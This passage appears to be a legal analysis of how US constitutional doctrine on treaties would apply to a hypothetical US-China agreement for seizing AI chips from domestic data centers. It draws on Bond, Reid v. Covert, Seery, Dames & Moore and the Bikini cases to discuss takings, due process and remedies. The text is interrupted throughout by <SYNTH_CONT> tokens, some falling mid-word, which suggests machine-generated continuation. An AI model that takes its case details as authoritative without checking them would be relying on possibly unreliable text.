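Justice Samuel Alito would have upheld the convention for real chemical weapons, whose control is a matter of great international concern, but not to the extent that it required Congress to punish conduct like Bond's. Under that approach, a chip agreement could be valid for Google's data centers but not for a small university cluster.

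### Replies and later remarks

The government warned the Court in *Bond* that a limit on Congress's power could weaken other countries' confidence in American promises. If Scalia were right, the President and Senate could make commitments for the country that Congress had no power to carry out. Sloss regards Scalia's view as far more dangerous than a bad reading of one statute, and thinks it conflicts with the structure and original understanding of the Constitution. In his title, he calls the majority's opinion the lesser of two evils. Scalia acknowledged that the Court had taken a position similar to *Holland*'s nineteen years before that case.

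Dodge would let the political branches set the limits on the treaty power. He points out that the Senate is already careful not to consent to treaties that intrude on the states, and that Congress rarely needs the treaty power to justify a law.

Rosenkranz counted the vote on Scalia's point as two to none, since the other seven justices did not decide it, and saw a hint that Alito might agree. The Court's later comments lean slightly the other way. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court voted seven to two to uphold a federal law on the adoption and foster care of Native American children. Writing for the majority, Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted that the treaty power does not literally authorize Congress to legislate. But she repeated, without criticism, the Court's earlier statement, drawn from *Holland*, that treaties can allow Congress to deal with matters it otherwise could not.

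That was a brief remark in a survey of Congress's powers over Native American affairs, and the law in question did not carry out a particular treaty, so the remark would not stop a later Court from adopting Scalia's view. Thomas and Alito, who had both wanted limits on the treaty power in *Bond*, dissented.

### Why Congress may not need the treaty power

Scalia's argument had such force in *Bond* because the government was relying only on the treaty. The government often defends federal criminal laws under Congress's power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, but it had told the trial court that it was not relying on that power here. This was a strange choice, since the case involved a chemical ordered on Amazon. The Supreme Court did not consider whether the commerce power would have been enough.

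Congress's power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers AI chips. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that Congress could ban people from growing marijuana at home for their own medical use, because the home supply could affect the national market. A company that uses its chips only for its own research, in a single building in Virginia, has a weaker case against federal regulation than those growers did, because it bought expensive equipment in a world market and its computing work competes with services that other companies sell across the country.

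The Court has struck down some laws for exceeding Congress's power under the Commerce Clause, including a ban on guns near schools in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). It saw carrying a gun near a school as a local, noneconomic activity. Owning a commercial data center is plainly economic. If Congress wanted more protection against a similar challenge, it could limit the statute to chips that had crossed a state or national border, which would exclude very few. That wording would also help satisfy the clear-statement rule by showing that Congress had considered the reach of its own power.

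Dodge and another law professor, Sarah Cleveland, have also argued that Congress could rely on its power to define and punish offenses against the law of nations. That power might support criminal penalties for breaking a chip agreement, but the commerce power would be easier to defend because its use does not depend on how a court classifies the treaty.

A chip statute would therefore probably survive even if the Court overruled *Holland*, but this would help the official in Virginia only after Congress had passed one.

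## Reid v. Covert: treaties and constitutional rights

Even if a court decided that AI chips were a proper subject for a treaty and that a chip agreement bound owners directly, the owner of the Virginia data center could still argue that the agreement violated a right the Constitution gives to individuals. The leading case on that argument is *Reid v. Covert* (1957), in which the Supreme Court released two women whom the military had tried abroad without juries. The government defended the trials partly by citing its agreements with Britain and Japan. Four justices replied that no agreement with another country can free the government from constitutional limits, and their view has since become settled law.

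### Two killings on American bases

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at the airbase in England where they lived. Dorothy Smith killed hers, an Army officer, at a post in Japan. Both women were civilians, but an act of Congress, the Uniform Code of Military Justice, let the military try anyone "accompanying the armed forces" abroad. Courts-martial, which used a panel of officers instead of a jury, sentenced both women to life in prison.

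A military appeals court threw out Covert's conviction because of errors over the insanity defense. The Air Force was holding her for a possible second trial when a federal judge ordered her release. Smith was in a federal prison in West Virginia, and her father unsuccessfully asked a court there to free her.

The Supreme Court heard the two cases together and ruled for the military in June 1956. The majority held that Americans tried by their own government in foreign countries for crimes committed there had no right to a grand jury or a trial jury. Three justices dissented and a fourth reserved his opinion.

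The Court then agreed to rehear the cases, which Bradley (2016), in *The Supreme Court as a Filter Between International Law and American Constitutionalism*, calls an unusual step. By the second decision, two members of the 1956 majority had left. According to notes on the case from Oxford University Press, Justice William Brennan had replaced one of them and voted for the women. Justice John Marshall Harlan changed his mind and wrote that the first decision had come too soon after the argument for him to think the issues through. In June 1957 the women won by six votes to two.

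### Justice Black's argument

A 1942 executive agreement gave American military courts exclusive jurisdiction over crimes that American servicemen and their dependents committed in Britain. In return, the United States promised that those courts would be willing and able to punish them. A similar arrangement applied in Japan. The government argued that Congress could authorize the courts-martial as a "necessary and proper" way of keeping these promises. Justice Holmes had reasoned similarly in *Missouri v. Holland* when he upheld the statute implementing the bird treaty.

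Justice Hugo Black, joined by Brennan, Chief Justice Earl Warren and Justice William Douglas, wrote that the "obvious and decisive" answer was that no international agreement could give any branch of the government a power "free from the restraints of the Constitution".

The Supremacy Clause makes federal statutes supreme law if they are made "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but treaties need only be made "under the Authority of the United States". This difference gave the government some room to argue that treaties do not have to comply with the Constitution. Black attributed the wording to the framers' wish to keep older agreements in force, including the peace treaties that ended the Revolutionary War. Those agreements predated the Constitution, so they could not have been made in pursuance of it. The treaty that the Court enforced against Virginia's debtors in *Ware v. Hylton* was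 one of them. Black found nothing in the framers' debates to suggest that they also meant to exempt later treaties from constitutional limits.

He then pointed to Article V, under which a constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. If a treaty could cancel a constitutional right, the President and two-thirds of the senators present could in effect amend the Constitution without the House or any state. Black considered amendment fast enough to be a realistic alternative, noting in a footnote that the states had taken less than two years on average to ratify each of the 22 amendments adopted by then.

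Black's last argument relied on the last-in-time rule, under which a later statute can override a treaty. Because that statute must comply with the Constitution, he thought it would be "completely anomalous" if the treaty did not have to.

### States' powers and individual rights

Black also had to explain why *Missouri v. Holland* was not a precedent for the government. The state had relied on the Tenth Amendment, which does not reserve the treaty power to the states. The Bill of Rights protections in *Reid* limit how the government may use powers it already has. Congress may build a post office, for example, but it must pay for the land. A chip owner who argued that computer hardware was a matter for Virginia to regulate would be repeating Missouri's losing argument. A demand for payment would instead rest on a limit of the kind Black enforced.

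This distinction answered some of the objections behind a political campaign against the treaty power. Holmes's opinion had alarmed people who thought a treaty could override the states, and it led to a failed effort in the 1950s to amend the Constitution, according to ChanRobles' legal annotation *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*. Senator John Bricker of Ohio, who led the effort, and his supporters feared that United Nations human rights treaties would change American law without a vote in the House.

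One version of the Bricker Amendment would have voided any treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution and given treaties domestic effect only through legislation that Congress could have passed without a treaty. In 1954 a milder version fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate. Three years later, Black's opinion endorsed the substance of the first restriction. The second would have stopped any official from collecting chips under a treaty alone, but it never became law, so owners still have to argue over whether a treaty is self-executing.

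### How much did the Court actually decide?

A government lawyer could find several weaknesses in *Reid* as a precedent. Black wrote for only four of the eight justices who took part. Justice Felix Frankfurter and Justice Harlan agreed that the women should go free, but only because they were civilian dependents facing capital charges in peacetime. Neither adopted Black's views on treaties. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, wrote that the cases did not concern the treaty power at all. No majority in *Reid* therefore held that treaties must respect individual rights, though no justice argued that treaties could override them.

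The case also involved executive agreements rather than an Article II treaty. Black acknowledged this, but replied that nobody could claim an executive agreement ranked higher than a treaty. That reply is sound, but it does not prove that treaties have the same limits, since a treaty might be able to do what a weaker agreement could not. The owner would do better to rely on Black's arguments about the Supremacy Clause and the amendment process, which apply directly to treaties and would make little sense if they covered only executive agreements.

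The right at stake might matter more. The women faced a possible death sentence without a jury, and Frankfurter and Harlan stressed that respecting their rights would cause few practical problems. Frankfurter noted that, in seven years, the Army had thought general courts-martial for murder advisable for only 13 civilians overseas. Paying for a large share of the country's AI chips would cost far more than giving those civilians jury trials. A judge who weighed the practical burden of each right, as Harlan did for trials abroad, might be less willing to protect a cloud company's right to compensation than Covert's right to a jury.

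Black rejected that kind of weighing. He saw no basis for choosing among the Constitution's "Thou shalt nots", and he quoted a senator who in 1881 had attacked the American consular courts in China. The senator said that if Americans were "too mean as a nation to pay the expense" of observing the Constitution in China, they should give up their concessions there. By the same reasoning, a government that found the chips too expensive should go without them.

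Harlan's more flexible approach also had a limit that helps the Virginia owner. He was deciding which constitutional rights applied to trials in foreign countries, where it might be hard to find jurors or bring in witnesses, and those difficulties would not arise in Virginia.

### How the rule became settled

Black's view dates back at least to the 1850s, when a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the French consul to testify in a criminal case, although a treaty protected consuls from such orders. The defendant had a Sixth Amendment right to call favorable witnesses. The judge later avoided a conflict between the treaty and the amendment by deciding that the amendment did not require the consul's testimony, but the dispute caused serious diplomatic trouble. Even so, Secretary of State William Marcy insisted that "the Constitution is to prevail over a treaty". Spiro, in *Treaties, international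 law, and constitutional rights*, adds that the United States afterward rejected treaty terms that would have given consuls this immunity.

Black quoted at length from an older Supreme Court case, *De Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890). Two French citizens claimed a share of land in Washington that had belonged to their uncle, an American. The common law did not let foreigners inherit land from an American citizen, but the heirs won by relying on an 1853 treaty with France. Justice Stephen Field wrote that the treaty power covered any proper subject of negotiation with another country, including how foreigners inherit property, but that it could not "authorize what the constitution forbids".

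Field did not need that limit to decide the case, because nobody had shown that letting the heirs inherit would violate the Constitution. In a dispute over chips, the government can cite *De Geofroy* to show that treaties may change who owns property in the United States, and the owner can still answer with the limit Field stated.

A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed Black's rule in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A District of Columbia law banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring the foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Michael Boos and Bridget Brooker wanted to stand outside the Soviet embassy with signs reading "RELEASE SAKHAROV" and "SOLIDARITY". To defend the law, the city relied on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which requires the United States to protect each foreign mission from intrusion, damage and any "impairment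 of its dignity".

Unlike the agreements in *Reid*, this was an Article II treaty. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, quoted Black's rule and called it "well established". She accepted that the country had a vital interest in complying with international law, but held that the ban on critical signs violated the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) note that free speech and other rights would raise separate challenges to an AI agreement.

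O'Connor left open whether international law could ever require courts to adjust their free speech analysis, because the ban failed even if protecting diplomats' dignity was a compelling interest. Congress had protected embassies outside Washington with a narrower law, which showed that the ban was unnecessary. She relied on Congress's judgment because Congress was mainly responsible for carrying out the convention. An official who collected chips under a treaty alone would have no such judgment to cite.

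Legal reference works now treat the rule as settled. O'Connor quoted a 1985 draft restatement under which international agreements are subject to the Bill of Rights. The fourth restatement, the American Law Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, contains the same principle. Spiro, who questions the rule, concedes that hardly any principle of American foreign relations law has wider support.

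### The right to be paid

The Takings Clause is in the Fifth Amendment, which also contains the grand jury right that Black enforced in *Reid*. The clause is worded as a prohibition, and nothing in Black's reasoning would protect one part of the amendment from treaties but not another. He also cited two cases on just compensation in a footnote about constitutional limits that apply outside the continental United States. One of them, *Mitchell v. Harmony*, concerned the army's seizure of a trader's goods during the Mexican War.

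That footnote could matter to American companies with data centers abroad. If American officials took a company's chips in another country, the company could cite *Reid* to argue that the Takings Clause still applied. Its claim would be much weaker if the other country's officials took the chips under their own law. Black noted that Americans abroad are generally subject to the criminal law of the country they are in, and their property is usually subject to local law too.

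A chip owner would get less from *Reid* than Covert did. The Constitution barred the military from trying her, so the Court released her. An owner who proved a taking would normally be paid but still lose the chips. A treaty that did not mention payment would not conflict with the Takings Clause, because the government could carry out the treaty and still pay the owner. If the treaty expressly denied payment, a court could refuse to apply that term and might leave the rest in force.

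The Senate could prevent some of this trouble before ratification. Bradley describes the Senate as another filter between international law and the Constitution. When it consented to some human rights treaties, it attached reservations stating that the United States was not agreeing to criminalize hate speech. Senators could likewise require a statement that the chip agreement does not limit any owner's right to just compensation. Owners would have that right anyway, but China would know before the agreement took effect that the United States intended to pay.

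### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without "due process of law", so the owner must usually receive notice and a chance to be heard by someone neutral. At a hearing, a company could dispute whether its cluster exceeded the threshold, whether it owned the chips, and whether the treaty gave the official any authority over it, but it normally could not argue that the chip agreement was bad policy. The government does not usually have to pay before it takes property.

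These disputes would matter most to small owners. Microsoft would clearly have more than 16 H100-equivalents, but a university with a mix of old and new chips might disagree with an inspector's calculation. The university would want a hearing before anyone destroyed its hardware, since a later ruling in its favor could not restore the chips.

The government would want to act before owners could hide their chips. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without advance notice, partly because someone could have moved it out of reach. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it generally required notice and a hearing before the government seized a house, which could not be hidden. Both cases involved forfeiture for drug offenses, not an ordinary taking, but the same distinction could also apply to chips. An owner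 could truck away a small cluster overnight, while emptying a large data center would take much longer and be easier to notice. A court might therefore let officials secure a small cluster immediately if a hearing followed quickly and they destroyed nothing before it.

A treaty with no implementing statute would have to supply this procedure itself or leave it to officials and judges. Leaving it to officials would be risky. In *Reid*, Black criticized the old consular system, which let one American official make criminal rules, arrest people and try them. He wrote that people ordinarily regarded this combination of powers as "the very acme of absolutism". Owners would make a similar complaint if the agency that collected their chips also wrote the rules and decided every dispute.

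### Do foreign policy needs weaken these rights?

Spiro's main historical objection is that treaties have sometimes prevailed over rights in practice, whatever courts said about the principle. His three examples, all from the nineteenth century, are extradition, the settlement of claims against foreign countries, and American consular courts abroad.

In 1890, Justice Field wrote in *De Geofroy* that a treaty could not authorize what the Constitution forbids. A year later, he wrote the Court's opinion in *In re Ross*, a case about the consular courts. An American consul in Japan had tried a sailor for murder without a jury, under a treaty with Japan. Field upheld the conviction because the Constitution "can have no operation in another country". On this view, the right to a jury did not apply in Japan, so the treaty did not have to override it.

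*Ross* is little help to an official in Virginia, where the Constitution plainly applies. Claims settlements are closer to the chip problem because they involve property and money, but the merchants whose claims against France the United States gave up had a weaker property right than a chip owner would. Neither example shows that a treaty can cancel a right that a court has found to apply.

Courts could still reduce the value of the right to just compensation. They could classify a restriction on chips as regulation instead of a taking, as the Court did with the feather sales ban in *Andrus v. Allard*, or they could accept a low valuation. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), which Black cited in *Reid*, the army had requisitioned a company's pepper during the Second World War. The Court agreed that the company had a right to just compensation but held that the government's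 own wartime ceiling price was enough. A chip agreement that barred most sales might similarly lower the market price before the government took the chips, and owners would argue that the government should not benefit from a drop it caused.

Spiro also suggests that a treaty might deserve to prevail over the Constitution in some cases, because countries increasingly share basic standards of human rights. That argument is strongest for a treaty that replaces an American version of a right with an international one. It is weaker for a treaty that takes chips without payment, because the owners would get no right in exchange.

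## Seery v. United States: suing for payment after a treaty

If the government took an owner's AI chips under a chip agreement, the owner would still have a right to just compensation, because treaties must respect the Bill of Rights (*Reid v. Covert*). But to collect the money, the owner needs a court that can order the United States to pay. In *Seery v. United States* (1955), the government argued that an agreement with Austria barred an American from suing over a house the Army had taken. The government lost, partly because the agreement had never gone to the Senate. The court did not decide whether an Article II treaty would have barred the suit.

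### An officers' club on an Austrian lake

Maria Jeritza Seery, a well-known opera singer, had lived in the United States since 1935 and became a citizen in 1944. She owned a lakeside estate at Unterach am Attersee in Austria, with a 24-room main house, a guest house, a boathouse and a bathhouse. In July 1945, about two months after Germany surrendered, the US Army took the estate for an officers' club. When Seery visited in the summer of 1948, she found the buildings badly damaged and nearly all of her furniture, silver, rugs and paintings gone. The Army paid nothing on the claim she filed, so she sued in the Court of Claims.

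In *Seery v. United States* (1955), the government argued that the Takings Clause did not apply outside the United States. The court had already rejected that argument in *Turney v. United States* (1953), which concerned radar equipment that the Army had recovered from a company in the Philippines. Judge Madden, who wrote the opinion in *Seery*, saw no reason to treat an American's house in Austria differently.

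The government also argued that the estate was enemy property, which an army may sometimes use or confiscate without paying. Madden answered that the executive branch had described Austria as a liberated country, not an enemy. He thought a field commander might need a building for a hospital or barracks, but that this hardly justified taking a luxurious resort property months after the fighting had ended.

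The government's last defense relied on a 1947 agreement between the US High Commissioner in Austria and the Austrian chancellor. The United States promised Austria about 308 million schillings, then worth some $15 million, to settle everything American forces owed there through June 1947. In return, Austria would handle the claims, including those of foreigners who owned property in the country. The government argued that Seery therefore had to seek payment from Austria.

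Madden rejected this too. The Constitution does not mention executive agreements, and he had "no doubt" that one could not impair a constitutional right. Congress had agreed to let owners sue for takings, and he thought it would be incongruous if the executive branch alone could cancel that consent. The other four judges agreed. The court awarded Seery no money because it had only assumed her account of the facts was true, and she still had to prove it at trial. *Executive Agreements and Emanations from the Fifth Amendment* notes that the government did not appeal (Oliver 1955).

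*Seery* would be very useful to a chip owner if the President collected hardware under a sole executive agreement. Even if the agreement set up an international compensation fund and directed owners to apply there, an American owner could cite *Seery* for the right to sue the United States.

### What if the Senate had approved the agreement?

Madden declined to say what "the true doctrine" was for ratified treaties that conflict with the Constitution. He also described a case that points the other way, *Hannevig v. United States* (1949), in which a Norwegian citizen claimed that the United States had taken his contract to have ships built in an American yard. A treaty between the two countries sent his claim to diplomatic procedures. The Court of Claims held that the treaty had withdrawn the United States' consent to his suit, so he could not continue in court.

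Madden also wrote that Congress could "probably" destroy a citizen's right to compensation in practice by withdrawing the government's consent to be sued. The right would still exist, but no court could enforce it.

Oliver imagined a later treaty with Austria, approved by the Senate, that confirmed the 1947 arrangement. If another American then sued over damaged property, the reasoning in *Seery* would require the opposite result. He expected supporters of the Bricker Amendment to exploit the suggestion that the government could take property without payment under a formal treaty.

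A government lawyer could also argue that, under the last-in-time rule, a later self-executing treaty can displace the Tucker Act. That argument has some force, but *Hannevig* concerned a foreigner whose own government could press his claim against the United States, which is an ordinary subject for a treaty. A cloud company in Virginia has no other government to negotiate on its behalf. If the United States and China agreed that the company could not sue, they would be bargaining away a claim in which China had no interest.

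Madden's remarks about treaties were also unnecessary to his decision. No court appears to have decided whether a treaty alone can stop an American owner from suing over property the government has taken.

### How a takings claim gets paid

In the Tucker Act, Congress consented to suits for takings. An owner with a claim above $10,000 sues in the Court of Federal Claims, a successor to the court that heard Seery's case. A judge decides these claims without a jury, and the Federal Circuit hears appeals. The owner has six years to file.

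The Court of Federal Claims may not hear a claim "growing out of or dependent upon" a treaty, but courts have read this restriction to cover only rights that the treaty itself created. It should therefore not bar a takings claim by a chip owner, whose property rights come from ordinary property law and whose right to payment comes from the Fifth Amendment. If a chip agreement promised owners a fixed price per chip, the restriction might bar a suit for that price, because the claim would depend on the treaty. Owners would do better to sue for just compensation under the Constitution.

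The money would come from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that Congress created in 1956. The Treasury uses it to pay final judgments and settlements against the United States when no other appropriation covers them. Congress initially capped each payment at $100,000 but removed the cap in the 1970s. A chip owner who won would therefore not have to ask Congress for money, unlike the merchants with old claims against France.

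The fund also weakens Justice Douglas's argument in *Youngstown* that a seizure needs Congress's approval because Congress must pay for it. Douglas wrote four years before the fund existed, and the government could now answer that Congress has already provided the money for any taking a court finds. An owner could reply that Congress meant to pay for lawsuits the government loses, not to finance a treaty it never voted on.

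The fund pays only at the end of a lawsuit, which can take years. A large cloud company could probably wait, and just compensation includes interest for the delay. A small company that had borrowed money to buy its cluster might go bankrupt first. If Congress disliked the chip agreement, it could also pass a law barring the fund from paying for chips, and owners would have judgments but no money until Congress relented.

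### When the official had no authority

The government owes compensation for a taking only if it authorized the official's action. If a soldier stole a chip from a data center, for example, the owner would have no claim to compensation from the government. The answer is less clear when senior officials take property for a public purpose but turn out to have lacked the legal power to do so.

The leading recent case arose from the pandemic. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting many tenants who had not paid their rent. In 2021 the Supreme Court indicated that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers. Landlords sued for compensation, and the government argued that it owed nothing because the order was unlawful and therefore unauthorized.

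The Federal Circuit rejected that argument. Judge Prost explained in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024) that an action can be "authorized" in a takings case without being lawful, as long as it is fairly chargeable to the government. It normally is if officials acted within the general scope of their duties or were trying in good faith to carry out an act of Congress. In one older case Prost relied on, Congress had let the Secretary of War take land within a survey to build a dam. The Supreme Court held in 1888 that the government would have to pay even for land outside the survey, because nothing suggested that the Secretary had taken more than the dam reasonably needed.

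Judge Dyk dissented in *Darby*, and the point remains unsettled. In the Federal Circuit's 2025 order refusing to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, a judge who agreed with the refusal wrote that the Supreme Court should decide what counts as authorized. The government twice asked for more time to seek Supreme Court review but then dropped the effort, according to Poist's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (2025).

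*Darby* is of limited help to chip owners because the CDC was relying on a statute, though it had misread it. An official who collected chips under a treaty alone would have no statute to rely on, and Prost's usual tests refer to measures that Congress approved. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), the Supreme Court wrote that what an official does "without the authority of the Congress" cannot create a claim against the government. A government lawyer could quote that sentence against an owner whose chips had already been collected.

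A court might dislike that defense if the President had publicly ordered the collection and the government had kept the hardware. The defense would be even weaker under a self-executing treaty, because the official would be carrying out federal law. If the treaty were not self-executing, the owner's better remedy would be an injunction, in which a federal district court orders officials to stop.

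An owner can usually get an injunction or compensation, but not both. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts will not block an authorized taking for public use if the owner can sue for compensation afterward. The steel companies in *Youngstown* won an injunction because President Truman had no authority to seize their mills. Justice Black noted that earlier decisions, including *Hooe*, cast doubt on whether the companies could have recovered money for an unlawful seizure.

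Owners used a similar approach before the Tucker Act. In *United States v. Lee* (1882), Robert E. Lee's son sued the federal officers who held the family's estate at Arlington, Virginia, part of which had become a military cemetery. The Supreme Court ruled that he could recover the land because the officers had no valid title to it. Congress then bought the estate from him for $150,000.

An injunction would help a company that wanted to keep training AI models much more than money would. But it would have to come quickly, because a judge can order officials to return seized chips only if they have not already shredded them.

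The order in which owners sue also matters. A statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the owner already has a suit pending elsewhere over substantially the same facts. A company that asked a district court for an injunction could not start a compensation suit until the first case ended. If that took more than six years, the company might lose its right to sue for money.

### Claims used as bargaining chips

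In November 1979, after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter froze Iran's assets in the United States. American companies with claims against Iran sued and obtained orders attaching some of those assets. One of them, the engineering firm Dames & Moore, claimed about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power program. The agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to cancel the attachments, return the frozen assets, and move the companies' claims to a new tribunal in The Hague.

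The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), although it was a sole executive agreement. The justices relied on a statute that gave the President power over foreign assets, and on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. They found that cancelling the attachments was not a taking of property, because the company had obtained them under a license the President could revoke.

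The Court thought it too early to say whether suspending the company's underlying claim was a taking. If it was, the company could sue under the Tucker Act despite the exception for treaty claims. Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that the government must pay when it uses private claims as "bargaining chips" in foreign policy.

The Ninth Circuit applied that idea to a formal treaty a year later. A Pan American flight crashed in Bali in 1974. A jury found the airline negligent and awarded $300,000 to one group of relatives and $651,500 to another. The Warsaw Convention capped recovery at roughly $10,000 per passenger, and a later agreement among the airlines raised the cap to $75,000. The relatives argued that the cap was unconstitutional.

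In *In Re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia on April 22, 1974* (1982), the judges themselves raised the question of whether the treaty's cap on damages might be a taking, and asked for extra briefs. Judge Fletcher held that the treaty displaced California law, which would have let the relatives recover in full. But a legal claim is property, so the United States would owe the relatives compensation if the treaty unreasonably impaired their claim. The Court of Claims could decide whether it had. Because that remedy existed, Fletcher did not have to strike down the treaty.

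This is the best appellate authority for a chip owner who wants payment after an Article II treaty. The treaty would remain in force, and the owner would collect the difference from the Treasury. The owner's claim would be easier than the relatives', because a court would not have to decide how much a treaty may reduce a lawsuit's value before the reduction becomes a taking.

Fletcher did not, however, find that the cap was a taking. She sent the case back for a new trial on whether Pan American had committed willful misconduct, which would have removed the cap. The treaty also did not mention suits against the United States, so the court did not have to consider a treaty that forbade them.

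### The people of Bikini and Enewetak

The worst precedent for owners comes from the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, which the United States administered after the Second World War. In the 1940s the government moved the people of the Bikini and Enewetak atolls off their land to test nuclear weapons. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Pevec, Waxman and colleagues wrote for the Enewetak owners says the people of Enewetak spent 33 years on a remote atoll, where they nearly starved. The government exploded 43 atomic and hydrogen bombs at Enewetak and vaporized part of it.

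Both groups sued for compensation in the early 1980s. While their cases were pending, the United States and the Marshall Islands' government negotiated a settlement as part of a compact that gave the islands self-government. The United States would pay $150 million into a fund, and a new tribunal would decide claims. The settlement also provided that "no court of the United States shall have jurisdiction" over claims connected with the tests. Congress enacted the settlement into law, and the courts dismissed the cases.

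The tribunal later awarded far more than it could pay:

| Owners | Award | Paid in 2002 and 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| People of Enewetak | $385.9 million | about $1.6 million |
| People of Bikini | $563.3 million | about $2.3 million |

The settlement had set aside only $45.75 million for awards to everyone in the islands. The Marshall Islands asked Congress for more money in 2000, but Congress did not act. The owners went back to court in 2006 and lost again in the Federal Circuit in 2009 (*People of Bikini v. United States*). Judge Rader wrote that the court's sense of justice made it difficult to turn the owners away. But Congress creates the lower federal courts and can limit what they hear, and the agreement's wording was clear. The Supreme Court refused to take the case in 2010.

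The islanders received more than the payments in the table. Congress had separately appropriated $90 million to resettle the people of Bikini, as the government pointed out in its Supreme Court brief, *John v. United States/People of Bikini v. United States* (Kagan, West and colleagues). Even so, no court could make anyone pay their award of more than half a billion dollars.

To do the same to American owners, a chip agreement would need equally explicit wording. Kagan and colleagues distinguished earlier laws that had capped spending, limited court review or declared compensation forfeited. To avoid a constitutional problem, courts had read those laws as still allowing Tucker Act suits. So a chip agreement that merely provided for "no compensation" might not stop an owner from suing.

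Congress had also enacted the Marshall Islands agreement as a statute. The case therefore does not establish that the President and Senate could close the courts without the House.

The islanders' case also differs because their own government had taken over their claims and settled them. No foreign government could settle a cloud company's claim against the United States in this way. The islanders' lawyers had conceded that Congress may close the courts to validly settled claims, but they argued that this settlement was invalid because the United States still controlled the islands when it negotiated the deal. The Federal Circuit treated the foreign government's authority as a political question and would not examine it.

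The government did not want its victory to depend on the settlement, so Kagan and colleagues argued that Congress could have withdrawn consent to the suits and offered nothing in return. If that is right, a chip owner's right to collect depends on the Tucker Act staying in force.

### Does the Takings Clause guarantee a lawsuit?

Property owners have a serious counterargument based on the Takings Clause, which is unusual in specifying its own remedy, just compensation. The Supreme Court has called the clause "self-executing" in several cases and has held that an owner's right to payment arises as soon as the government takes the property. Owners argue that if Congress could cancel that right by closing the courts to their claims, the government could ignore the clause whenever it liked.

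In 2024 the Supreme Court had a chance to settle whether the Takings Clause itself authorizes owners to sue. Texas had built a barrier about three feet high along the middle of a highway to keep one side open in floods. During two storms the barrier held water on the land of Richard DeVillier and his neighbors, ruining homes and crops and killing livestock. More than 120 owners sued Texas directly under the clause, and Texas replied that it does not authorize anyone to sue.

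Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court in *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), observed that constitutional rights do not usually come with a built-in right to sue. He thought the Court's earlier cases did not "cleanly answer" whether the Takings Clause is an exception. The Court did not have to decide, because Texas law already allowed a suit for compensation. Lower courts disagree on the question, and the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Claims in DeVillier v. Texas Awash in Procedural Matters* lists the Fifth and Ninth Circuits among those that reject direct suits.

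The next important ruling may come from a dispute over seven horses. Fulton County, Georgia, seized them from Brandon Fulton in an animal cruelty investigation and later dropped the charges, but neither returned the horses nor paid for them. Fulton could not recover under the usual federal civil rights statute because he had not shown that a county policy caused his loss. In 2025 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit let him sue directly under the Takings Clause. Judge Robin Rosenbaum reasoned that the Constitution guarantees two specific remedies, just compensation and habeas corpus (a court's power to review whether someone's imprisonment is lawful), and that neither depends on the legislature's willingness to provide it.

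Chief Judge William Pryor dissented, arguing that the Constitution may recognize a remedy and still leave Congress to decide how people can sue for it. He also objected that the panel's approach would strip the federal and state governments of their immunity from suit.

A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Fulton v. Fulton County Board of Commissioners* (2026), criticized the panel for requiring any substitute to match the constitutional remedy almost exactly. It proposed a lower standard, under which a state's procedure is adequate unless it is illusory or unavailable. If courts applied that standard to the federal government, owners would still have a good argument against a fund that paid less than 1% of its awards.

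The full Eleventh Circuit threw out the panel's ruling in May 2026 and agreed to rehear the case (inversecondemnation, *CA11 to consider self executing just compensation en banc*, 2026). Its twelve active judges heard arguments in October. Judge Kevin Newsom wondered how everyone could have misunderstood the law for 80 years. Judge Adalberto Jordan asked how an owner could ever get paid if no statute offered a way to sue. The federal government supported the county, according to *In legal fight, Atlanta's 'Urban Cowboy' may help all property owners* (Manins, 2026). Manins could not tell from the judges' questions which side would win.

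A chip owner would need the answer only if a treaty, or a statute passed later, took away the Tucker Act remedy. Even then, a complete victory for Fulton would not settle the owner's case, because the United States has an immunity from suit that counties lack. A judge could accept that the Takings Clause lets people sue counties and still hold that suing the United States requires its consent.

### Who has been paid?

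Most owners who complained that American foreign policy had reduced the value of a claim against another country have lost. In *Belk v. United States* (1988), former hostages in Iran objected that the deal freeing them also barred them from suing Iran. The Federal Circuit found no taking, partly because the hostages had benefited most from the deal. In *Abrahim-Youri v. United States* (1997), people with small claims against Iran complained that a lump-sum settlement had given them too little. The same court held that people who do business abroad must expect governments to settle such disputes.

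Courts have also denied compensation to people with frozen assets. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), sanctions against Libya stopped a Cypriot businessman from exercising his options to buy stock in an American company before they expired. The Federal Circuit ruled that he had no right to compensation because the government had restricted what he could do with the options but had not taken them for itself.

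Owners have usually received payment when the government took over physical property or a business for its own use. During the First World War, the government requisitioned two ships that a New York yard was building for a Russian company. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the company could sue for just compensation.

*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) is even closer to a data center seizure. In 1943 the government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. Pewee's managers kept running its mine, but they had to fly the American flag and post signs calling it United States property. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a taking that required payment, even though the company had kept title and stayed on the site. Pewee recovered only $2,241.26, for losses caused by a wage increase, so chip owners who prove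 a taking may also recover little if they cannot show large losses.

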